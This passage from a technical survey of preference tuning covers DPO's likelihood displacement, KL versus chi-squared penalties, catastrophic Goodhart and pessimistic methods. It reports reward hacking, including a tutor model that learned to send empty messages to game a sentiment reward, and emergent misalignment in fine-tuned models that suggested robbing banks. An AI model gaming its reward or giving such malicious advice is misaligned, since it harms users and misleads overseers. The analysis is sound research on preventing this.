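The responses in the data came from the models being trained, so a mismatch between the data and the reference model can't explain the unsafe outputs. The labels also accounted for safety, since the refusal was preferred in every pair that contained exactly one. But for over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Those pairs show which refusal is better, but not that complying is worse than either.

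Razin and colleagues derived a score to find the pairs responsible. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²,

and it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback, pairs with higher scores produced more displacement in every model they tested, while counting the differences in wording didn't predict it. In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering stopped working when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

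Practitioners often check training by counting how often the tuned model ranks held-out pairs correctly, relative to the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that this accuracy can't show that the model writes better responses, since both responses in a pair may have become less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that this drop in likelihood, called displacement, can be especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct.

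Displacement isn't always this severe. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that answer questions about images, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. The positive value means the preferred responses were still more likely than at the start. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a term raising the probability of preferred responses largely suppressed the decline, but didn't test whether displacement would have occurred without it.

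In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also corresponds to a second objective, which penalizes changes only to responses in the data. Under KL, each response contributes t log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability, where t is its probability under the policy divided by its reference probability. The value of t log t is 0 when t = 1 and lowest when t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so making responses in the data less likely can lower their part of the penalty. In the usual objective, the penalty on responses outside the data offsets this reduction, but the second objective omits that penalty. Its best policy therefore cuts every response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data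 has at least as high an estimated reward.

Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the resulting loss to summarize Reddit posts. The new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. They show that a penalty must be lowest at t = 1 or above to prevent displacement in their second objective, but meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the probability goes to good responses.

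## Which penalties keep a language model within its data?

The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Because logarithms grow so slowly, tuning can make a rare response far more common while adding little to the penalty.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million tries, and tuning raises that to one in ten. The KL divergence, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

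0.1 × log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06.

The average density ratio is

0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 10,000.

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is about 0.11. The change raises the expected reward enough to offset this penalty if the reward model scores this response just 1.1 points above the others.

Suppose the reward model overrates this response by 10 points and gets all the others right. Its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0001, so a held-out test would show almost no error. After tuning, it overrates the model's responses by 1 point on average. The KL divergence of 1.06 doesn't look alarming, but the average density ratio of 10,000 does predict an error this large, since the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1.

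### Rewards with heavy tails

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization in RLHF and found that true performance starts to fall once the KL divergence grows too large. Later experiments showed a similar decline in DPO. However, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of reward model error, no limit on KL is tight enough to keep the error under control.

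Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow. For example, suppose the reward model's error on the reference model's responses exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Each row of the table describes a policy that makes only the largest errors more common.

| Errors made more common | Chance before tuning | Chance after tuning | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Average density ratio |
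|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The last policy writes ordinary responses 99.999% of the time, so its true quality has barely changed, but its average score is 15 points higher. Continuing the table would bring the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Comparing occupancies instead of actions, which helped in the diabetes simulator, doesn't prevent it.

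A chi-squared penalty would detect these policies, because the average density ratio rises down the table. But the chi-squared inequality gives no useful bound on the average error if the error's variance is infinite, as it would be if the probability of an error above x fell only as 1/x^1.5.

A KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β then raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the improvement in the score is real. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with such errors, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality itself has no upper limit.

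Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for a Llama chat model's responses roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

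If reward models have light tails, though, overoptimization needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling responses. The highest scores then all go to middling responses, and further optimization stops helping. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2023 experiments had them.

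Catastrophic Goodhart may also be rare in practice. The policies in the table are only some of the ones that score well, and training might not find them. A bounded reward rules them out, but clipping the reward can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward gets the same reward for losing a lot as for losing everything, so it has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

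### Replacing KL with chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio minus 1, and the same average appears in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues use this connection in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to turn a penalty into a form of pessimism.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and let C be a policy's average density ratio. The reward model can overrate the policy by at most √(C × ε²). For any positive β,

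√(C × ε²) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

because the average of two positive numbers, here βC and ε²/β, is at least the square root of their product. Subtracting βC/2 from a policy's estimated reward therefore leaves an overestimate of at most ε²/(2β), whatever the policy. Subtracting that constant as well gives a lower bound that holds for every policy at once, which is all the proof for pessimism needs. The shortfall against any comparator is at most

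βC + ε²/β,

where C is now the comparator's coefficient. If ε² is 0.01, the comparator's coefficient is 4 and β is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.4. The tuned model's own coefficient doesn't appear. (Human comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which changes the constants but not the argument.)

An engineer could fit a reward model and maximize the penalized score with reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues also derive a version that skips the reward model, as DPO does. They call it chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. The derivation goes like this:

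1. Let z be a response's density ratio, π(y)/π_ref(y). Both penalties are averages of some function f(z) over the reference model's responses. For KL, f(z) = z log z. For half the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)².
2. Under the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the penalized score. So r(y) = β f′(z) + a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO's implicit reward.
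3. For chi-squared, f′(z) = z − 1, and the equation can fail. Take two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, and let β = 0.1. The equation says their ratios differ by 10, but the two ratios add up to 2. The best policy drops the worse response completely, and then its ratio of 0 no longer reveals its reward.
4. Adding the two penalties fixes this. With f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, the derivative is z + log z. As z approaches zero the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the best policy never drops a response completely.
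5. Putting this into DPO's loss gives −log σ(βφ(z⁺) − βφ(z⁻)), where φ(z) = z + log z, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

χPO changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log z with z + log z. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ so that its magnitude is at most twice the maximum reward.

χPO behaves like DPO for responses that become much less likely, because the logarithmic term in its implicit reward dominates. The two methods differ greatly for responses that become much more likely. Making a response 100 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 4.6β under DPO and by about 104β under χPO, so the same evidence that a response is good justifies a far smaller increase in its probability under χPO.

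If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference model does. Under KL alone, the limit is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

A cap on density ratios also limits harm that the reward doesn't measure. If 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is harmful, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives harmful responses at most 0.11% of the time at β = 0.1. The KL limit at the same β is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee. However, the recommended β in the theory shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons. A hundred times as much data would lower β from 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the cap from 11 to 101. To keep the cap low for safety, an engineer has to hold β fixed and accept a lower stated reward.

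### The guarantee and an assumption behind it

With a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall against any comparator is at most about

V × e^(2R) × √(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n).

Here C is the comparator's average density ratio, and V is the largest difference in implicit reward between two responses under any candidate policy. This is a single-policy guarantee. C is 1 when the comparator is the reference model, so with enough data the tuned model can't be much worse than the reference model on the stated reward.

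Huang and colleagues compare χPO with DPO on an example with four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons between them. The reference model writes a standard response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a poor response otherwise. The standard response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but which is which must be learned from the comparisons. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset, and then the learner can only guess. The table shows what happens after a wrong guess, for n = 1,000 and β = 0.05.

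| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 99.4% |
| Rare, wrongly rated best | 0 | 0.05% | 96% | 0.5% |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. DPO relies on it almost entirely, which makes every response in the data less likely. χPO stays with the standard response, which is the best the data can support.

A larger β would protect DPO here, but Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large β hurts performance. With both prompts, no β makes DPO's shortfall shrink faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

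The guarantee depends heavily on V being small. χPO's loss, like DPO's, involves only responses in the data, so it doesn't directly stop training from moving probability to a response that nobody compared. Suppose the tuned model writes such a response 10% of the time and the reference model writes it once in a million tries. At β = 0.1, the response's implicit reward is about 10,000. The theory excludes this policy by assuming that no candidate policy has implicit rewards that extreme. Huang and colleagues point out that removing all such policies wouldn't remove χPO's best one, because its implicit rewards are already within the limit. With DPO, the same step could remove the best policy, which may have enormous probability ratios to the reference model. But in a real training run, nobody removes these policies from the set that a network can represent.

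The reinforcement learning version avoids the problem by penalizing whatever the tuned model writes. Huang and colleagues replace the ratio π/π_ref in its penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η, and prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on V. This version takes more compute because the model has to write new responses during training.

χPO may not prevent likelihood displacement either. The mixed penalty is lowest at a ratio of about 0.57, which is higher than KL's 0.37 but still short of the 1 that Pipano and colleagues' condition requires.

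### Summaries of Reddit posts

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on one task, summarizing Reddit posts, with a reference model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
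| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings for DPO, in the first row, the difference between DPO and χPO is well within the margin of error. But χPO tolerates bad settings better. DPO collapses at the smaller β, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. This matters because an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't easily tell which settings are bad.

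Comparing χPO and DPO at the same β somewhat favors χPO, because its penalty is stronger. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, and a fairer test might give DPO a larger β. χPO also suffered from overtraining at β = 0.05, losing more than 8 points between the second and fourth passes. Huang and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

### Where the guarantee runs out

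The factor e^(2R) can make the bound useless. Raising the reward range from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 9 million, before counting the effect on V. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is 5 points better than another, people prefer the worse one only about once in 150 comparisons, so learning how large the gap is takes a great many comparisons. Other analyses of preference data have the same problem.

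The best β depends on the comparator's coefficient C and true reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A default β proportional to 1/√n gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C, which makes the bound five times larger when C is 25.

The guarantee also doesn't apply when the responses came from a source other than the reference model, as in the lucky-win examples from Rashidinejad and Tian. A response can then be common under the reference model but nearly absent from the data, and the penalty won't discourage it.

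Finally, people's preferences may not fit any reward. Suppose responses A and B tie in the data and response C never appears. In one world, C ties with A and always beats B. In another, C ties with B and always beats A. Each world has an unbeatable response that makes up half the data, so its coefficient is only 2. But the learner can't tell from the data which world is real, and whatever mixture of A and B it chooses, C beats that mixture at least 75% of the time in one of the two worlds. This can't happen under Bradley–Terry, because A and B would have equal rewards and C would do equally well against both.

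Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for general preferences like these. They offer a self-play version of χPO, which requires the data to cover a near-best reply to every policy. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) require only that the learned policy hold up against rival policies limited to responses in the data. With C excluded, A and B are both acceptable answers.

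### Adding a supervised term to DPO

A popular remedy for overoptimization adds to DPO a supervised loss that rewards the model for giving high probability to responses in the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for it. The derivation starts from a sound pessimistic method that chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across rewards that fit the comparisons reasonably well. That method is hard to train, so the derivation swaps the order of choosing the policy and choosing the reward. It first finds the reward under which even the best policy scores poorly, then uses the best policy for that reward. After some algebra, this becomes DPO plus a supervised loss.

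The swap is valid if the set of candidate rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. In the example with two rare responses, suppose the only candidates are "the first is best" and "the second is best". Neither the comparisons nor the supervised term favours one over the other, so the method has to choose arbitrarily, as DPO does. If the average is also a candidate, it gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the same as the standard one. The method then selects that candidate, and the resulting policy produces the bad response only 0.1% of the time.

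Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex set, since the average of two networks' outputs usually isn't the output of any single network of that size. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the method has no single-policy guarantee, however the supervised term is weighted. The method may still help in practice, as it did with refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, combine the supervised term with a penalty on long responses and an adjustable noise term for each comparison. The noise term can account for a mistaken label, which limits how strongly any single comparison can affect training. Their guarantee for the combination, DPO-COV, also requires the set of rewards to be convex.

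Each part was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against a version of GPT-4.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 5.50% |
| DPO with the noise terms | 7.04% |
| DPO with the length penalty | 7.30% |
| All three (DPO-COV) | 7.61% |

Adding only the supervised term made DPO worse. The full method did best, but with a supervised term only a tenth as strong. The gaps were small, and the results suggest that mislabelled comparisons and a bias towards long answers were bigger problems here than overoptimization.

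Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, address the lost probability directly by adding a term that maintains the total probability of the preferred and rejected responses, adjusted for length. They applied it to DPO and to SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. The added term reduced displacement and improved the trade-off between the quality of the model's writing and its general abilities.

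### Pessimism about the reward instead of distance

KL and chi-squared both measure how far the tuned model has moved, not how uncertain the reward model is about the new responses. Penalizing that distance can be needlessly strict, because an unusual response may closely resemble thousands that people have judged, just as a 5 mg dose was easy to evaluate from records of 0 and 10 mg. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't take such similarities into account, while those of some other methods do.

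Gupta and colleagues make the preference model pessimistic. In their method P3O, the language model learns to write responses that the preference model rates highly, while the preference model learns to rate those responses lower. PRPO is a simpler version for ordinary reward models. They compared both with DPO and with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on summarization and on training a helpful assistant, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, another language model, as the judge. With every method tuned for its best result, DPO and REINFORCE needed strong KL penalties to avoid reward hacking, and their performance levelled off below that of P3O and PRPO.

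Win rates can hide reward hacking, though. Gupta and colleagues also tested a method that used a preference model without pessimism. On the assistant task, it won about as often as their own method, but its responses were much longer and contained odd patterns.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the KL penalty. Without it, training against an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, but training against one fine-tuned to be pessimistic produced good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference model, which a strong KL penalty would have excluded.

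Dropping the penalty also removes the protection against unmeasured harms, such as the liver damage from treatment B in the clinic. If the reference model sounds overconfident in 1% of its medical answers, and people have rated thousands of those overconfident answers highly, tuning without the penalty could make every medical answer sound overconfident. The mixed penalty with R = 1 and β = 0.1 would limit the increase to a factor of 11.

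### Pessimism when choosing a response

Engineers can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N means more optimization. Suppose the reward model scores most responses at 0.5 but wrongly gives a 1 to a bad response that the reference model writes once in 1,000 tries. Best-of-N picks the bad response 1% of the time for N = 10, 63% of the time for N = 1,000, and almost always for N = 10,000.

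Huang and colleagues' paper on best-of-N proposes an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy makes each response (r̂(y) − λ)/β times as likely as it is under the reference model, or drops it if its score r̂(y) is below λ. The value of λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from this policy, the method draws responses from the reference model and accepts each with a probability proportional to that factor. In the example above, with β = 0.1, it picks the bad response about 0.6% of the time. Drawing more responses brings the output closer to the intended policy but doesn't change the policy itself.

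This method provably gets the best possible guarantee in terms of the average density ratio, which best-of-N doesn't. It also doesn't get worse as N grows beyond a certain point. On the GSM8K problems, where best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, the new method's accuracy rose with N and then levelled off for several language models. Its ratios also stay within the 1 + R/β cap once N is large enough. Unlike χPO, it doesn't depend on how a network generalizes to responses outside the data, because it returns only responses the reference model generated.

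The chi-squared penalty still does not account for whether a response resembles the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for unfamiliar responses to best-of-N. The penalty is inspired by random network distillation, in which one network is trained to copy another's outputs on familiar inputs, and large copying errors mark an input as unfamiliar. The paper proves that such a penalty improves on best-of-N, but only in a simplified model of language and rewards.

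## What if the reference model is itself the weak point?

KL and chi-squared penalties measure how far a tuned model has moved from its reference model, but engineers usually care about how far it has moved from the behaviour of people they trust. The reference model only approximates that behaviour, so a tuned model can stay close to the reference model while behaving very differently from those people.

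Suppose a model learns to prescribe from the records of doctors who never give drug D, but it gives D 1% of the time. Its error as an imitator, KL(doctors‖model), is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Tuning then raises the rate of D to 10%, so KL(tuned‖model) is 0.14 nats. Both numbers are small, but KL(tuned‖doctors) is infinite because the doctors never gave D. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that two small KL divergences put no limit on the third.

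Ordinary training does little to prevent this kind of error. A language model is trained to give high probability to what people wrote, which amounts to minimizing KL(people‖model). Giving 1% to a drug that the doctors never use raises this divergence by 0.01 nats, while giving a one-in-a-billion chance to a drug that they use 1% of the time raises it by 0.15. Training therefore penalizes a model much more for leaving out things people do than for adding things they don't. The penalty used in tuning, KL(tuned‖model), then counts those additions as acceptable behaviour.

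A stricter penalty has the same problem. Capping density ratios at 10 would still let D rise from 1% to 10%. The bound on unmeasured harm is based on the reference model's harm rate, which may be well above the doctors' rate.

### Hypotheses that no record can rule out

Would a better imitator fix this? Cohen and colleagues study an idealized one, a Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could describe how the demonstrators behave. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, then rises or falls depending on how well the program predicts the records. The imitator's probability for an action is the weighted average of the probabilities that the programs give it. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

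We can add a clause to any program that describes the doctors well: once a patient over 120 years old appears, do whatever earns the most reward. The original and extended programs make identical predictions until that patient appears, so no amount of data collected before then changes their relative weights. If the clause takes 100 bits to write, the extended program has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the original's weight. Every program has an extended version, so together these versions have at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight.

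When the patient arrives, an optimizer can start following the clause. The imitator assigns that course of action at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the optimizer does, so the KL divergence over all the optimizer's remaining actions is at most 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages at most about 0.00007 nats per action.

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the KL divergence needed for near-maximal reward depends on the description length of the reward, the triggering event and the target level of reward, not on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More data helps only by using up simple events that could serve as triggers. This happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering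 new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Part of the problem is the familiar weakness of KL. Following the clause could make a course of action up to 10³⁰ times as likely, which a chi-squared penalty on the whole lifetime would heavily discourage. But that protection depends on the imitator assigning the behaviour a tiny probability. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, a density ratio of 1,000 is enough to make the behaviour certain.

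The theorem fits current language models only loosely:

- No language model performs Solomonoff induction. Neural networks do leave some probability on almost everything, but nobody has shown that the amount depends on program length.
- The optimizer in the theorem lives one long life and can wait for something new to happen. Preference tuning usually treats each response as a separate episode, though a model working as an agent has much longer runs.
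- The optimizer also has to be capable enough to find a policy with near-maximal reward.
- The reference model is often a chat model that has already been through preference tuning, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it isn't a pure imitator of anyone.

The simpler point about the two directions of KL needs none of these assumptions.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. It played a student in a written conversation, while a copy tuned by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a small sentiment model. The teacher had a fixed KL budget, relative to the original Mixtral, for each whole 256-token conversation.

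With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral assigned higher probability to further ones, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher's behavior shifted in the same direction, but it couldn't stay silent throughout.

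In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Making conversations longer without raising the KL budget didn't make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should track the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

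A policy that always shows some behaviour has a KL divergence of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model shows it. A budget of 10 nats is enough for any behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers stay silent even that often in real conversations, which would mean that Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way, but they didn't measure it. The experiment shows that an optimizer can steer a language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern within a small KL budget. It doesn't test the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal.

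### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is pessimism about what the demonstrators would do. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, suppose two programs are still plausible:

| Action | First program | Second program | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
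| Drug A | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Drug B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Drug D | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 80%, and the imitator asks a human for help the other 20% of the time. As long as the set contains the program that truly describes the doctors, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the doctors do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the doctors, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the doctors. If the doctors never give D, no policy with a finite budget can give it.

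The set can be made large enough to contain the true program with any desired probability below 1. A larger set means more requests for help, but these become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. An ensemble of models might replace the set of programs, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble when a catastrophe is possible, because its members could all miss the same possibility. The method also limits performance, since it rules out actions that are better than anything the demonstrators might do.

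### What a stronger model makes reachable

Leftover probability is also what makes fine-tuning useful. Best-of-N sampling can only select good responses that the reference model sometimes writes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a pretrained model covers such responses with a coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N, when y comes from π.

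Here π is a policy that does the task well and π̂ is the pretrained model. The ratio is the density ratio from single-policy coverage, with π as the comparator. The profile is the share of π's responses for which that ratio is at least N, so a small value means good coverage.

Suppose the good policy always writes one correct solution to each mathematics problem. The pretrained model writes that solution one time in 5 for half the problems, one time in 200 for another 40%, and one time in 100,000 for the last 10%. Then Cov₁₀ is 50% and Cov₁₀₀₀ is 10%. With 1,000 draws and a perfect checker, best-of-N solves almost all of the first 90% of problems and about 1% of the rest.

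Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With a number of draws proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by an amount roughly proportional to Cov_N. Good coverage is sufficient because a few times N draws will almost certainly include a response with probability 1/N, and it is necessary because N draws will usually miss a much rarer one. The result assumes that the true reward is used to pick the winner, so it doesn't contradict the decline in accuracy under a learned reward model. The exact coverage that reinforcement learning needs is less clear, though they cite evidence that current methods can fail without it.

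Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the training text, rather than optimizing coverage directly. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, and coverage can be good even when that divergence is very large. Suppose a response makes up 1 in 1,000 of the true distribution, and a simple model learns its frequency from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in them, in which case the model assigns it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N, because the missing response makes up only 0.1% of the true distribution.

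Longer responses widen the gap between KL divergence and coverage. A response's KL divergence sums the errors on its tokens, so it can grow in proportion to length. If it reaches 100 nats, the standard KL-based bound would require about e¹⁰⁰⁰ draws to get within 10% of the good policy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL grew with length, but the coverage profile didn't. Coverage also predicted best-of-N success better than KL when N was large, and coverage sometimes got worse during training while KL was still improving.

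Coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy because a model loses more log-likelihood the more it underestimates the probability of a recorded response. If the true source is N times as likely as the model to produce a recorded response, that record lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N relative to the source's. A model that underestimates a share ε of n records by this factor loses about n × ε × log N. Training picks the candidate with the highest likelihood, and the theory assumes that the true source is among the candidates, so the chosen model must make up its loss by fitting other records better than the source does, which it can only do by chance. How much it can gain by chance depends on how rich the set of candidates is and needn't grow with the length of the responses. One part of the bound on ε therefore shrinks as 1/(n log N). The other part, which covers responses too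 rare for the data to reveal, shrinks as n grows but much less as N grows.

Chen and colleagues discuss only good responses, but their argument also applies to harmful ones. Pretraining also improves coverage of harmful text if the data contains enough of it. A stronger model is therefore likely to give usable probability to a larger number of harmful responses, as well as helpful ones, and a limit on density ratios will then exclude fewer of the harmful responses.

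For example, suppose a weak model writes working instructions for a dangerous procedure once in a trillion responses, and a strong model does so once in 10,000. Capping the density ratio at 11 limits the tuned weak model to about one in 90 billion, but allows the tuned strong model up to 11 in 10,000. Keeping the strong model to one in a million would require a cap of 0.01, which is impossible because density ratios average 1 under the reference model, so the cap can't be below 1. Engineers would have to lower the reference model's own harm rate first.

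A stronger reference model can also be safer, because a model that imitates careful people more accurately should assign less probability to things they would never do. Which effect is larger depends on the data and any safety training, and the theory doesn't settle it.

### Narrow data, broad changes

The guarantees for preference tuning also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption about pretraining and later training, and note that relaxing it adds another coverage coefficient. If medical questions make up 1% of the tuning prompts but half of the prompts in use, the density ratio for those prompts is 50. If the tuning data contains no medical questions, the guarantee doesn't cover them, but tuning can still change the model's answers to them because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

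In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training GPT-4o on correct answers to the same questions didn't cause the effect. Reinforcement learning also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded bad answers.

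Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much a KL penalty helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on four sets of subtly harmful answers and calculated the penalty only on the training data. The table shows the percentage of unrelated questions that received coherent but misaligned answers, from one training run each. Before training, the rate was 0.08%.

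| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

Training on legal examples without a penalty made misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 300 times as common, so at least some responses must have had density ratios that high. The figure is imprecise because the starting rate was so low. Within the training subject, the model was only learning what the examples showed. No reward estimate was wrong there, and lowering the estimates to allow for uncertainty would not have helped. The method assumes that the prompts in use resemble the prompts in training, and that assumption failed.

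The KL penalty reduced the spread by about 90%, even though it never measured the model's behaviour on the unrelated questions. No coverage guarantee predicts this. The penalty presumably works because smaller changes on the training prompts mean smaller changes to the shared parameters. It also made the model learn less from its training data. On an artificial algebra task with the operators' meanings swapped, the model learned to solve about a third of the problems without the penalty and almost none with it. But the penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

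Mixing in general examples addresses the prompts directly. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. Misalignment on unrelated questions fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the narrow task.

### Which prompts change

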